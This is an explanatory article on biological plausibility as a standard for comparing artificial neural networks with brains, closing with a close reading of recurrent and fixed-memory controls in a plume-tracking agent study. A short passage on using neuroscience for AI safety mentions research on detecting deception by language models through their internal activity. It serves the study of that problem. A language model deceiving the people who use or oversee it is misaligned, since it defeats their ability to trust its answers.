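# Biological plausibility as a criterion for comparing artificial neural networks with brains

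## What is compared, and what "biologically plausible" refers to

In computational neuroscience, biological plausibility is the degree to which a model of a nervous system agrees with what biologists know about real ones. The phrase comes up most often in discussions of artificial neural networks, which are computer programs loosely modelled on nerve tissue that acquire an ability through training rather than explicit programming. A researcher trains a network to do something an animal also does, such as recognising objects or holding a cue in memory for a few seconds, and then compares the trained network with the animal.

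Artificial networks and brains can be compared in behaviour, internal activity or structure. In *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes*, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2021) trained networks to steer a simulated flying insect towards the source of an odour in shifting wind. The simulated insects moved in ways that resemble the flight of real ones. The networks' internal activity reflected head direction and the time since the last whiff of odour, both of which matter to insect navigation, although nobody had built them in. Whether such resemblances reveal anything about the mechanism in the insect's brain (the parts, activities and organisation that together produce what the brain does) depends partly on how brain-like the network was to begin with.

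In *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, Yang and Wang (2020) reserve the term "artificial neural network" for models that take some inspiration from neuroscience but whose builders do not make biological justification their main concern. They explain that some abilities, such as object recognition, are so complex that hand-built models struggle to reproduce them, whereas training generates a candidate model fairly efficiently. Researchers can therefore start with a model that performs the task and then ask whether it works the way a brain does.

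### Units, weights and training

An artificial unit does a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products along with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed curve f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f is tanh, which maps any total to a value between −1 and 1. The weights represent synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A large positive weight means that one unit strongly excites another, and a negative weight means that the first unit inhibits the second.

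The weights start out random. The researcher then defines a loss L, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and the training procedure moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

Δw = −η ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. For a network with no layers between input and output, and a loss equal to half the squared error, the rule changes the weight from input j to output i in proportion to (targetᵢ − yᵢ)xⱼ. If the output was too low and the input was positive, the weight goes up. The change depends only on quantities available at the two ends of the connection.

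Units between the input and output, known as hidden units, are harder to train because the task does not specify what their activity should be. The standard solution is backpropagation, which *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described for networks with any number of intermediate layers. It starts from the errors at the output and works backwards, layer by layer, to calculate how much each hidden unit contributed to them. A task-trained network is one that gets its weights by training on a task rather than by fitting brain recordings.

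The description so far assumes supervised learning, where every input comes with a correct answer. Laboratory animals are rarely given correct answers and are often trained with rewards such as juice, which is closer to reinforcement learning. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that, at each time step, receives an observation from its environment, produces an action that changes the environment, and receives a single number as reward. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward over time. The agents that Singh and colleagues trained observe three numbers (two for the wind, one for the odour concentration) and output a turn and a forward movement. They receive a large reward for reaching the odour source and a smaller one for getting nearer to it.

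### Feedforward, recurrent and fixed-memory networks

In a feedforward network, signals pass once from input to output, with no loops and no state carried from one moment to the next. This is enough to name the object in a photograph, but not to guide an insect that has lost a scent, because the right movement may depend on whether the scent vanished a moment ago or several seconds ago, and the current input is "no odour" in both cases.

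A recurrent network has units that feed back on one another, so its activity at one moment depends on its activity at the moment before. Singh and colleagues used the simplest version:

h(t) = tanh(W_h h(t−1) + W_x x(t) + b)

The inputs at time t are x(t). The hidden state, h(t), is the list of the recurrent units' activities at that time, and it serves as the network's memory. W_x holds the weights from the inputs to the units, W_h holds the weights among the units, and b holds the biases. Each new state combines the previous state with the current input. Because h(t−1) was itself computed from h(t−2) and x(t−1), it can retain traces of much older inputs without extra units to store them.

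If we ignore the tanh, a single unit with a feedback weight of 0.9 retains 90% of a brief input's effect after one step, about 35% after ten steps and about 1% after forty-four. The memory fades gradually, with no definite end. A larger network has many patterns of activity, each fading at its own rate. A pattern that shrinks to λ times its size each step has a timescale of 1/|ln λ| steps, or about 9.5 for the single unit. Singh and colleagues estimated these timescales for their trained agents. In one agent, the longest was 56.5 steps and the next longest was 13. Training produced these values, so the researchers had to measure them afterwards.

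A fixed-memory network gets its past in another way. It is a feedforward network F that receives the last k inputs all at once:

output(t) = F(x(t), x(t−1), …, x(t−k+1))

A network whose only memory is a window of the last k inputs has those inputs in full detail and nothing older. If an agent senses three numbers per step and k is 12, the network takes in 36 numbers at every step, 33 of them from earlier steps. This would be a strange way for a brain to work, because something would have to store recent inputs exactly and present them again at every step. Singh and colleagues describe such networks as "far from being biologically plausible", but trained some anyway because a researcher can set k precisely. An abstract control is a network included in a study like this for one property that can be set exactly, not for any likeness to the brain.

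A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, takes in a stretch of text all at once and computes its output from learned, weighted combinations of the text's word fragments. The stretch has a maximum length, called the context window. Text outside the window has no direct effect on the output, so the window is a fixed memory with a very large k.

Rumelhart and colleagues showed that a recurrent network run for three steps performs the same calculation as a feedforward network with three layers, provided that each layer has the same weights. Training uses this equivalence by unrolling the recurrent network into a stack of copies, one per time step, and sending the errors back through the stack. For any task of limited length, then, a recurrent network has a feedforward equivalent that behaves identically. The feedforward network needs a separate set of units for every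 time step, while the recurrent network reuses one set, but no test of behaviour alone can detect this difference.

### The features that "plausible" may refer to

Complaints about realism are nearly as old as backpropagation, the training method. Crick (1989), in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, judged most of the new networks "unrealistic in important respects". His objection carried weight because he had co-discovered the structure of DNA and was by then a neuroscientist. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* (2021) quotes a more specific remark from 1989, that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation". Rumelhart and colleagues had already written that their procedure, in its current form, "is not a plausible model of learning in brains". The usual reason given for doubting it is that the correction to each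 connection depends on the strengths of other connections further along, and a neuron has no obvious way to get that information.

But learning is only one respect in which a network can be unrealistic, and it helps to take them separately.

The difference people tend to notice first is that neurons send spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing pulses, while most artificial units output a continuous number. Čevora (2019), in *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this matters less than it appears to, because a single spike usually has little effect and what seems to count is the rate of spiking, which is a continuous quantity. On this view, a unit's output represents a firing rate. The view is weaker where the exact timing of spikes carries information, and neurons do respond to temporal patterns in their input.

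According to Dale's law, a neuron's type fixes the sign of its outgoing connections, so an excitatory cell excites all its targets and an inhibitory cell inhibits all of them. In the recurrent formula above, every column of W_h would then contain weights of only one sign. Ordinary training does not enforce this constraint, and the same unit usually ends up exciting some of its neighbours and inhibiting others.

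Networks and brains can also be compared by their wiring (which cells connect to which, and how densely), whether they contain loops, and what form their memory takes. The learning rule has its own standard of realism. The traditional biological candidate is Hebb's rule of 1949, under which a connection strengthens when the cells at both ends are active together. Modellers regard it as plausible because it uses only local information. Finally, the comparison can include features outside the network itself, such as the data it trained on and the body, if any, through which it senses and acts.

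A model can do well on some of these and badly on others. The plume-tracking agent is recurrent and operates in a simulated world with statistically realistic odour plumes, but Singh and colleagues left out spikes, biological wiring and the mechanics of flight to keep the analysis manageable. The language network in *Causal Influence of Linguistic Learning on Perceptual and Conceptual Processing* has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It uses spiking cells, inhibition and wiring based on anatomy to model how word learning might shape perception and concepts.

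| Feature | Plume-tracking agent | Language network |
|---|---|---|
| Unit type | Continuous values | Spikes |
| Excitatory and inhibitory cells | No separation | Separate |
| Wiring | No biological constraint | Sparse local links; links between areas follow anatomy |
| Recurrence | Yes | Yes |
| Form of memory | Hidden state | Activity in groups of strongly linked cells |
| Learning rule | Reinforcement learning by gradient steps | Hebbian |
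| Training data | Simulated plumes, with rewards | Activity patterns imposed on model areas |
| Body | No wings or muscles, but speed and turning limits from fruit flies | None |

We can't say which of the two is more plausible until we specify which rows matter. The rows also have different standards for plausibility. Anatomists can check a wiring diagram against tissue, but nobody knows the brain's full learning rule, so calling a learning rule "plausible" means only that it requires nothing neurons are known to lack.

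The most systematic attempt to set out such requirements is that of Pulvermüller, Tomasello and colleagues (2021), in *Biological constraints on neural network models of cognitive function*. A biological constraint is a specific fact about brains that a model has to respect. Pulvermüller (2023), in *Neurobiological mechanisms for language, symbols and concepts*, goes through the list in order of scale:

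- the model of the single neuron;
- plasticity and learning, meaning how connections change;
- local circuits, including excitatory and inhibitory cells and the links between them;
- the regulation of activity, which keeps it from dying out or running away;
- the division of the brain into areas;
- the long-distance connections between those areas;
- the combination of all these scales in a single model.

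The list covers anatomy and physiology, so it understandably has no separate entries for training data or the body, but the omission matters for anyone comparing behaviour.

Pulvermüller adds that each constraint can be met to different degrees. A modeller can satisfy the neuron constraint with a unit that gives a graded response, with one that accumulates input until it fires, or with a simulation of ion channels and transmitter release. Simulating billions of neurons in the finest detail would take far too long, so modellers have to decide which parts to model in detail. His own example of a network that addresses all seven constraints uses a rather crude neuron that represents average activity and does not spike.

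Few models address all seven, and common types miss different ones. Convolutional networks, the standard feedforward networks for images, have sparse connections that preserve neighbourhood relations, as the cortex does, but their areas are connected in a simple sequence, unlike the much more complex network of areas in the cortex. Recurrent networks add connections within an area. Whole-brain models take their long-distance connections from measurements of real brains, but typically reduce each area to a single element, which leaves out local circuits.

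### Marr's three levels

Some of these features concern what a system does, and others concern what it is made of. The usual terms for this distinction come from the vision scientist David Marr, who explains it in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982) using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The top level describes what a device computes and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers expect from a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the total, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition, regardless of how the register works inside.

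The middle level is the algorithm, along with the way the system represents its inputs and outputs. The register could hold prices as decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry, or it could work in binary, and the customer would see the same total. The bottom level is the physical implementation. A child who adds on paper from right to left, carrying as needed, may follow the same algorithm as the register but uses a pencil and a brain instead of wires and transistors.

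When a task-trained network and an animal both perform a task well, this shows at most that they match at the level of the problem, and even that match may be partial if the network's rewards or training data differ from the animal's. To say that they use the same algorithm is a further claim. Spikes, Dale's law and wiring belong mainly to the implementation. The form of memory belongs partly to the algorithm and partly to the implementation. Keeping a fading summary of the past is a different algorithm from keeping an exact list of recent inputs, but the loops that maintain the summary are physical.

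The levels are also not independent of one another. Marr notes that some algorithms suit some hardware better than others. A conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates, whereas a brain has on the order of ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, because biological wires are easy to make and can grow in three dimensions. An algorithm that does many things in parallel therefore suits a brain but is often awkward to run on a conventional computer. Facts about wiring can thus be evidence about the algorithm that runs on it, though they are rarely decisive.

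## Whether plausibility should be a criterion, and for which questions

A model can be realistic in its wiring and unrealistic in its learning rule, so a researcher who calls it "biologically plausible" hasn't said much. Love (2020) concludes in *Levels of biological plausibility* that neuroscientists should drop the term.

### Love's case against the term

Love describes the brain as mechanisms nested inside mechanisms, much as a car contains a braking system that has parts of its own. Spatial memory, for example, depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, where connections strengthen through a process that involves a particular receptor molecule. No level is more biological than the others, so it would be strange to criticise a theory of how people categorise objects for lacking ion channels (the pores that let current into a neuron), or a model of ion channels for being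 unable to categorise objects.

Love also complains that the term presupposes the answer to the research question, since neuroscientists could recognise a biologically plausible model on sight only if they already knew how the brain works. In practice they have often judged models by appearance. They called early neural networks plausible because they had many connected units, although most of those models were never compared with brain data. They called ACT-R implausible because it describes thinking as a set of if-then rules, yet researchers have used it to interpret brain scans of people doing mental arithmetic.

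Love would drop the term "biological plausibility" and use model selection instead. Researchers would list the findings a model should account for and compare rival models on them, either by weighing each model's fit against its complexity or by testing it on data not used to fit it. Complexity counts against a model because fitting the actual result is weak evidence for a model that could have fitted almost any result.

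Two imaginary models of object recognition illustrate the idea. They are equally complex and do equally well overall, but each accounts for a different part of the data. One is a deep network trained with backpropagation that best fits recordings from the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas most involved in recognising objects. The other uses a learning rule inspired by apical dendrites, the long branches that extend from the main excitatory cells of the cortex, but fits those recordings less well. Someone who studies dendrites will probably find the dendrite-inspired model more plausible, and someone who records from visual areas will prefer the backpropagation network. "Plausible" then seems to mean, in Love's phrase, "fitting the data one values".

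Model selection doesn't break this tie. The backpropagation network is the better choice if only the visual recordings count, but not if only the dendrite findings do. If both count, Love says researchers need more experiments. The advantage of this approach is that everyone can see which data the choice was based on. Love accepts that theory guides the choice of data, and that those data can include a biological fact. For example, a researcher might require that artificial firing rates stay below the maximum seen in real neurons.

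This leaves less to argue about than the word "vacuous", which Love uses, would suggest. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a model M given data D is

P(M | D) ∝ P(D | M) × P(M)

If two models fit D equally well, the choice between them depends on P(M), how credible each one was beforehand. *Neural models that convince* (2007) gives plausibility roughly this role. It lists evidence-based assumptions, fit to existing data, and new predictions as three sources of support for a model. Love could reply that the evidence behind the assumptions is more data and belongs in D. The result is the same either way, as long as nobody counts the evidence twice. The objection is still reasonable as a demand that people name their evidence.

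A study that Love contributed to shows how this can work. Prototype models of categorisation hold that people store an average of each category, while exemplar models hold that they store individual examples. Behaviour on the task didn't favour either account, but changes in brain activity tracked the internal state of the exemplar model more closely. Neither model contained anything resembling a neuron. Brain data can therefore help choose between models that are not biologically detailed, provided someone has already thought of the models.

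### When a model has to map onto the brain

Model selection does not determine which data a model should account for. Philosophers who study mechanisms have an answer for explanatory models. Kaplan and Craver proposed in 2011 that the variables in such a model must correspond to the components, activities and organisation of the real mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables to causal relations among the components. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes this requirement and discusses what it could mean for computer simulations of interacting agents.

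The requirement is needed because prediction can succeed without it. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (van Bree, 2023) gives the example of a speedometer, whose pointer predicts the car's speed very accurately but does nothing to make the car move. To understand the car, we need predictions based on the parts that drive it. The best check is to change one of those parts and see whether the car responds as expected.

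In van Bree's account, a neural mechanism has both an algorithm and the physical parts that carry it out, so neither a list of neurons and synapses nor a program with no link to neurons is enough on its own. Even a model with both may show only how a brain could do something, not how it actually does it.

*Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* points out a difficulty with trained networks. A typical one has dozens or hundreds of units and many more connections, none of which corresponds to anything known in the cognitive domain being modelled. Cao and Yamins respond in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021) that neuroscientists usually can't pair up individual neurons in two monkeys, so they match whole populations of cells. Cao and Yamins would hold a network to the same standard and also require a description detailed enough to run. By that test, some task-trained networks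 count as mechanistic models.

Allowing a loose mapping makes the requirement achievable, but it is riskier when comparing a brain with a network than when comparing two brains. Two monkeys share a mechanism because they share ancestors, so a loose mapping between their brains is fairly safe. A network has no such ancestry, so a mapping loose enough to match two monkeys' brains might also match a monkey's brain to a network that works quite differently.

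The mapping also does not have to include everything. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (2020) gives the example of replacing all the chemistry of a synapse with its net effect, an increase in the receiving neuron's firing rate. Modellers still have to choose which details to keep. Bernáez Timón, Ekelmans and colleagues make one of the more forceful calls for realism in *How to incorporate biological insights into network models and why it matters* (2022). They want models of brain circuits to be consistent with the measured connections, reproduce the recorded activity and perform the task, all at once. They argue that an artificial network may achieve the same function as a circuit by a different mechanism, so analysing the network may not reveal how the circuit works.

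Yet their review also shows that the right amount of detail varies with the phenomenon:

- Units that are simply on or off are enough for a network to store memories.
- Questions about the timing of spikes need a neuron that accumulates input and fires, but the shape of the spike can be left out.
- The shape of the spike matters in some studies of synchrony, because it can push a network out of synchrony.
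- A network of excitatory cells alone can't settle at realistic spontaneous firing rates, so a model of those rates needs inhibition.
- The time course of synaptic currents can change a network's rhythm.

Each added detail brings more parameters and makes the model harder to analyse. Bernáez Timón and colleagues warn that the wrong details can obscure the mechanism of interest. They disagree with Love about whether "biological realism" is a useful name for the goal, but, like Love, they would ask what the model is for before asking what it should contain.

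### Idealised networks and cognitive plausibility

Stinson (2019), in *From Implausible Artificial Neurons to Idealized Cognitive Models*, proposes to understand the unrealistic features of neural networks as idealisations, like the frictionless planes that don't exist but are still useful in physics. According to Stinson's earlier *Cognitive Mechanisms and Computational Models* (2013), the idealised network would be a model of a "generic" mechanism, which it approximates. Many particular brains or circuits can share this type of mechanism, along with the causal powers that come with being of that type.

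One of Stinson's examples is lateral inhibition, in which active cells suppress their neighbours. This exaggerates the difference between a strongly driven cell and a weakly driven one beside it, whatever chemicals carry the inhibition. A network of simple arithmetic units with the same arrangement produces the same effect for the same reason, so we can learn about lateral inhibition in an eye from such a network even though its units are otherwise unlike cells.

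The argument depends on having reason to think that the network and the brain circuit share the same type of mechanism. For lateral inhibition, anatomists can look for the inhibitory connections. For a large network trained on a complicated task, researchers may not know what type of mechanism it contains until they have analysed it, so calling it an idealisation at the outset assumes part of what the comparison is meant to establish. Some other networks are not meant as idealisations, such as a fixed-memory network included as an abstract control.

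Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, argue for putting cognitive plausibility ahead of biological plausibility. They want models to have abilities that psychologists find in people, such as learning a new concept from a few examples and reasoning about what causes what. They argue that much of what people claim to know about neural computation is too uncertain to rule out a good theory of thinking. For example, researchers would have lost a very productive method if they had abandoned backpropagation when Crick and others called it unrealistic.

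That order of priorities makes sense for someone who wants a theory of human thought or a machine that thinks like a human. It is less useful for working out which of two circuits is in the brain when both would produce the same thoughts.

### From a match to a mechanism

Say that a network performs the task and its activity correlates well with brain recordings. It is tempting to conclude that the brain works the way the network does. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, write out the reasoning they find behind many such conclusions:

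1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, then it does what humans do.
2. This model correlates with the data.
3. Therefore, it does what humans do.

The argument is logically valid, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone really believes the first premise. They point to how researchers respond when networks fail on adversarial images. These images are altered so slightly that people don't notice, yet the change can make a network label a panda as a gibbon. If matching people on ordinary photographs implied seeing as people do, this failure would show that the network had never matched people on those photographs. Researchers usually conclude instead that the network needs different training or a different design.

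The believable premise is that if a model works as the brain does, it should correlate with brain data. But concluding from this premise and a correlation that the model works as the brain does is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. It is like concluding that it must have rained because rain makes the street wet and the street is wet.

Guest and Martin illustrate the danger with two identical-looking clocks, one driven by cogs and the other by a chip. Both show the right time, but studying the cogs would teach us nothing about the chip. This is an example of degeneracy, in which many internal solutions produce the same behaviour or recorded activity. Philosophers usually say "multiple realizability" when different mechanisms perform the same function. A review by He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) of what interpreters of AI systems can learn from neuroscience cites work on degeneracy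 in small biological circuits, where very different patterns of connection produce the same function.

One could object that science would make little progress if it allowed only deduction. A doctor who infers an infection from its symptoms also reasons backwards from effect to cause. Guest and Martin acknowledge that this kind of reasoning, called abduction or inference to the best explanation, has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. They answer that it works only when there are good explanations to choose from, and they suspect that the field doesn't have them yet.

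So the form of the inference can't settle whether it is a good one. What matters is how likely the match would have been if the network and the brain worked differently. In terms of odds:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match | same mechanism) / P(match | different mechanism)

Suppose a researcher starts with a 20% belief that a network and the brain use the same mechanisms, and would expect a match 90% of the time if they did. A match would raise that belief to only about 22% if networks with different mechanisms would also match 80% of the time, but to about 69% if they would match just 10% of the time.

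Estimating the denominator of that fraction requires testing other networks that are known to work differently and counting how often they also match. This is the best argument for including abstract controls, and it explains why an implausible network can be informative. If a fixed-memory network matches the recordings as well as a recurrent network does, then the recurrent network's match is poor evidence that the brain uses recurrence. That result would be harder to interpret if the control were itself rather brain-like.

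### Four uses of a comparison

Much of the disagreement so far comes from people wanting different things from a comparison.

| Purpose | Constraints that matter most | What can often be left out |
|---|---|---|
| Finding what a task demands | The animal's inputs, goals, body and surroundings | Spikes, cell types, detailed wiring |
| Predicting recordings | The same stimuli as the animal, and separate data for testing | Any realism that doesn't improve prediction |
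| Identifying a mechanism | Whatever differs between the rival mechanisms, such as wiring, cell types or timing | Details that make no difference between the rivals |
| Understanding an AI system | The assumptions behind the method borrowed from neuroscience | Resemblance between the AI system and a brain |

A network doesn't have to resemble a brain to show what a task demands. If a network that remembers only 12 steps can do a task, then the task doesn't require a longer memory. The task does have to be realistic, though. A simulated world with steadier winds or clearer smells than the real one might need less memory, and the result would then hold only in the simulation. Failure is harder to interpret than success, since a network may fail because of poor training even when its architecture is capable of the task.

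The researcher also has to check that the network learned the intended task. He and colleagues discuss convolutional networks, which often recognise objects by texture, whereas people rely more on shape. This difference could mean that the network and the person do the same task with different algorithms. It could equally mean that the network has learned a different task, recognising textures, which happens to give the right answers on most photographs. Marr's levels don't determine which description is correct, so behavioural tests that separate texture from shape are more useful here than adding biological detail.

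Researchers can usually ignore the learning rule when asking whether a task is possible with a given kind of memory, but not when asking how an animal learns the task or how much practice it needs.

**Predicting recordings.** Someone may want predictions for their own sake, for example to choose images that will strongly activate a particular neuron. The standard tool is an encoding model, a statistical and usually linear mapping from the network's internal activity to the recordings. Love's proposal fits this purpose almost perfectly, because the relevant data are easy to identify and a biological constraint is worth including only if it improves predictions on new data. But accurate prediction is not by itself an explanation, as the speedometer example shows, and prediction scores may not distinguish well between networks.

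The mapping requirement and the constraints that Bernáez Timón and colleagues call for matter most when the goal is to identify a mechanism, because a claim about a mechanism implies what would happen if a part were changed. If an experimenter silences the inhibitory cells in an animal, a model can predict the effect only if it contains something that corresponds to those cells. A network whose units each excite some neighbours and inhibit others has no separate inhibitory group to silence.

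But the same reasoning limits how much realism is needed. If two explanations of a brain rhythm differ only in how long inhibitory currents last, the timing of those currents has to be realistic. The detailed shape of each neuron may not matter, unless it changes what the two explanations predict. Modellers can't always know in advance which details matter. *Neural models that convince* suggests building several models of the same tissue at different levels of detail, so that the detailed models constrain the simpler ones and the behaviour of the simpler ones constrains the detailed ones.

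### Using neuroscience to understand AI systems

For the fourth purpose, the artificial network is the thing to be explained rather than a model of something else, and the brain sciences supply the methods. Interpretability research tries to explain a trained network's outputs in terms of its internal workings. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) argues that this matters for safety because testing a system's behaviour can reveal only the problems that testers think to look for. Looking inside the system might reveal others and help to tell whether a false answer comes from ignorance or deception.

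One argument for borrowing methods from neuroscience is that doing so has already worked. Mineault and colleagues describe how researchers found units that detect curves in a network trained to classify images. The researchers identified candidate units by finding the images that activated them most, then presented curves of many orientations and curvatures and plotted each unit's response. Visual neuroscientists have long used the same procedure on cells in the cortex. The researchers then wrote the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, and it reproduced the main findings from the trained network. This work required units with measurable responses and connections that someone could read, but it did not require the network to be biologically plausible.

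He et al. similarly apply Marr's levels to deception by language models. A researcher would first define which behaviour counts as deception, then ask whether the model's internal activity separates deceptive answers from honest ones, and finally trace the components that contribute to the difference. He et al. think interpretability research has concentrated on components and given too little attention to defining the behaviour.

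Recordings in mice show that activity all over the brain carries information about what the animal sees and does, but an experimenter who can read this information out of an area hasn't shown that the area uses it. The same caution applies to information that a researcher extracts from a layer of a language model. Experiments that remove a component can mislead too, because AI systems can sometimes compensate for the loss, and a component that normally contributes a lot may then look unimportant.

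The case against relying on the analogy is that the two kinds of system differ in ways that affect the methods. He and colleagues list several places where it can mislead:

- **Units.** A real neuron has complex chemistry and working parts of its own, which an artificial unit lacks. Biology therefore has many ways to carry out one algorithm. In an artificial network, the line between algorithm and implementation may be less clear.
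- **Access and noise.** Brains can respond differently to identical trials, and experimenters can observe or alter only a small part of them. The researcher controls the randomness in an artificial network and can often edit it directly.
- **Learning and organisation.** It is still disputed whether brains use anything like backpropagation. If their learning rules are more local, brains may be more modular, and functions may be easier to assign to particular places in a brain than in an AI system.

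Mineault and colleagues add that brains and transformers handle time differently. Many brain circuits are recurrent, and neuroscientists have powerful methods for describing how the state of a recurrent system changes from one moment to the next. Transformers have no natural description of that kind, so some of the best tools in neuroscience don't readily apply to them. These tools may become useful again for newer networks that do carry a state forward. Biologists also learn a lot by comparing related species, but artificial networks don't inherit an evolved structure the way animals do.

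Some of these differences help researchers apply neuroscience methods to AI systems. Full access makes many experiments easier in an AI system than in an animal, and it removes the need for methods designed for noisy and partial recordings. For example, a researcher can copy activity from one run of a network into another and observe the effect on the output, which is rarely feasible in a brain. The sensible test for a method is whether it depends on something the AI system lacks. An analysis that assumes a recurrent state may do so, but measuring a unit's responses does not.

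Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability researchers may already have absorbed many of the insights neuroscience had to offer. They see more neglected opportunities for neuroscientists to adopt methods developed on artificial networks, where researchers can inspect every weight and activation and run experiments without animals.

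## Fixed-memory networks as controls for artificial agents

In *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, the journal version of the plume-tracking study, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023) compared recurrent agents with fixed-memory networks to find out how much memory the task requires. They worked in simulation partly because it wasn't technically feasible to record much neural activity from small insects in free flight. Their controls show fairly well how much memory is needed, but less clearly why the recurrent agents did better.

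### The task and the agents

Turbulent air breaks a smell into patches separated by clean air, so an insect can't find the source just by moving towards stronger smell. Flying insects typically surge upwind when they detect a smell. When they lose it, they fly from side to side across the wind, which biologists call casting.

The simulated source sits in a flat arena of 12 by 10 metres and releases puffs of odour at random times. A wind of 0.5 metres per second carries the puffs away, with small random pushes to the side, and each puff grows and thins as it travels. The agents faced four conditions:

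- wind from a constant direction;
- wind that turns once, by 45 degrees;
- wind that changes direction about every three seconds;
- wind from a constant direction, with only 40% as many puffs.

An agent senses the wind relative to its own heading, and none of its three inputs gives its location. It acts 25 times a second and has 12 seconds, or 300 steps, to come within 20 centimetres of the source. It also fails if it strays more than two metres from the plume.

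In the recurrent agents, the inputs go to a layer of 64 recurrent tanh units, whose hidden state goes to two small feedforward networks, also with 64 units per layer. One of these, the actor, chooses the next movement. The other, the critic, is used only during training and estimates how much reward is still to come. If a movement leads to more reward than the critic estimated, training makes the actor more likely to repeat it. The training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how much one update can change the actor's choices, so an unrepresentative batch of attempts can't undo much of the earlier learning.

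The agent earns 100 points for reaching the source, loses 10 for straying from the plume, and receives a small penalty at every step to encourage speed. Singh and colleagues also rewarded it for getting closer to the source because training was impractically slow otherwise. An insect cannot know its distance from the source, so the training is a poor model of how insects acquire the skill, even if the trained agent is a good model of the skill itself.

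The controls have windows of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 steps and the same layer width, rewards and training method. The researchers trained each of the seven architectures, including the recurrent network, 14 times from different random weights, making 98 runs in total. They tested every trained agent on 240 attempts per wind condition, combining 15 starting places, two starting times and eight initial headings. They then analysed the best five agents of each architecture.

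The recurrent agents generally found the source more often than the controls in every condition, and the gap was widest when the wind changed direction. Controls with longer windows succeeded more often in changing wind. Singh and colleagues write that longer windows also helped when odour was sparser, but they report a statistically significant improvement only for changing wind. They conclude that reflexes and memories shorter than about half a second may be enough in constant wind, while longer memory is crucial when the wind shifts.

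The shape of the plume may explain this. In steady wind the plume points back at its source, so an agent that has just lost the odour has a good chance of finding it again by flying across the wind. When the wind turns, the odour already in the air keeps its old arrangement and drifts sideways as a band, and an agent that flies straight upwind soon leaves it. Knowing which side of the band it left from, and how long ago, would help the agent get back, but its current inputs don't contain this information.

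### What the control isolates

The six controls differ only in how many past readings they receive and in the weights needed to receive them. Their improvement with longer windows is therefore good evidence that older readings are useful for this task in changing wind. An ordinary recurrent network couldn't provide this evidence, because its memory can't be set to exactly six steps.

The window sets an exact limit on the network's memory, but an agent's movement might also carry information about its past. The wind the agent senses includes the flow of air from its own flight. If an agent always speeds up after losing the odour, sensing that fast airflow could keep it searching many steps later, after the odour has dropped out of its window. A 12-step agent may therefore behave as if it remembered more than 12 steps, so the window is only an approximate limit on the agent's memory.

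The comparison between the controls and the recurrent agents is less clean, because they differ in several ways at once.

### How the recurrent agents differ from the controls

The most important difference is probably memory length. At 25 steps a second, the longest window covers about half a second, and the recurrent agents retained information for longer. Singh and colleagues compared the hidden state with running averages of past odour over different periods. For odour concentration, the best match was an average over 6 to 12 steps, depending on the agent. For odour encounters, the moments when an agent meets odour after a gap, the best match was over 40 to 62 steps, with a mean across the five agents of 47 steps, or 1.9 seconds.

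These averages give more weight to recent moments, so the 47 steps are not a sharp cut-off. If 47 is the "span" of the average, as statistical software commonly defines it, the weight is multiplied by 1 − 2/(47 + 1), or about 0.958, with each step back in time. About 60% of the total weight (0.958¹²) would then fall on moments before the most recent 12 steps, which none of the controls could access.

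The match was weaker for encounters than for concentration, with an R² of 0.59 against about 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit), and the network may not use this average at all. But other measurements also suggest a memory longer than 12 steps. In the five recurrent agents, the slowest-fading pattern of activity had a timescale of between 56.5 and 116.5 steps, or 2.3 to 4.7 seconds. The agent that the researchers chose at random for their main illustrations had the shortest. Most patterns in every agent faded within 12 steps, and only two to four per agent had longer timescales, so the long memory is a small part of the network's activity.

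The other measurement comes from behaviour. About half a second after losing the odour, the recurrent agents began making large movements, usually across the wind. They switched to spiralling or weaving 1.0 to 1.5 seconds after the last odour, depending on the agent. After 12 steps without odour, all of a 12-step control's odour readings are zero, so it can't distinguish half a second from a second and a half except through its wind readings. That is likely to be a serious handicap. When Singh and colleagues tried to predict the recurrent agents' movements from the current inputs and four remembered quantities, the time since the last odour was always one of the two most useful predictors.

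So the recurrent agents may have done better simply because they remembered more of the past. A fixed-memory network with a window of two to five seconds might have done just as well.

They also had more adjustable weights. Counting only the layer that receives the inputs, and leaving out biases, a k-step control has

64 × 3k = 192k weights

and the recurrent layer has

64 × 3 + 64 × 64 = 4,288 weights.

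A 12-step control therefore has 2,304 weights, a little over half as many as the recurrent layer. (The preprint's appendix numbers the readings from 0 to 12, which would make 13 readings and 2,496 weights if taken literally.) The two would be about equal with a 22-step window, while a 47-step control would have 9,024 weights, more than twice as many as the recurrent layer. Researchers who keep the layers at 64 units can match the recurrent agents' memory or their number of weights, but not both.

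Singh and colleagues also report training the two groups differently. The recurrent agents trained for five million steps, the first million in constant wind and the rest in changing wind. The controls trained for two million, all in changing wind. The researchers chose durations long enough for training to settle, and starting with constant wind helped the recurrent agents but not the controls. This makes the difference less worrying, although training can still settle on a mediocre solution.

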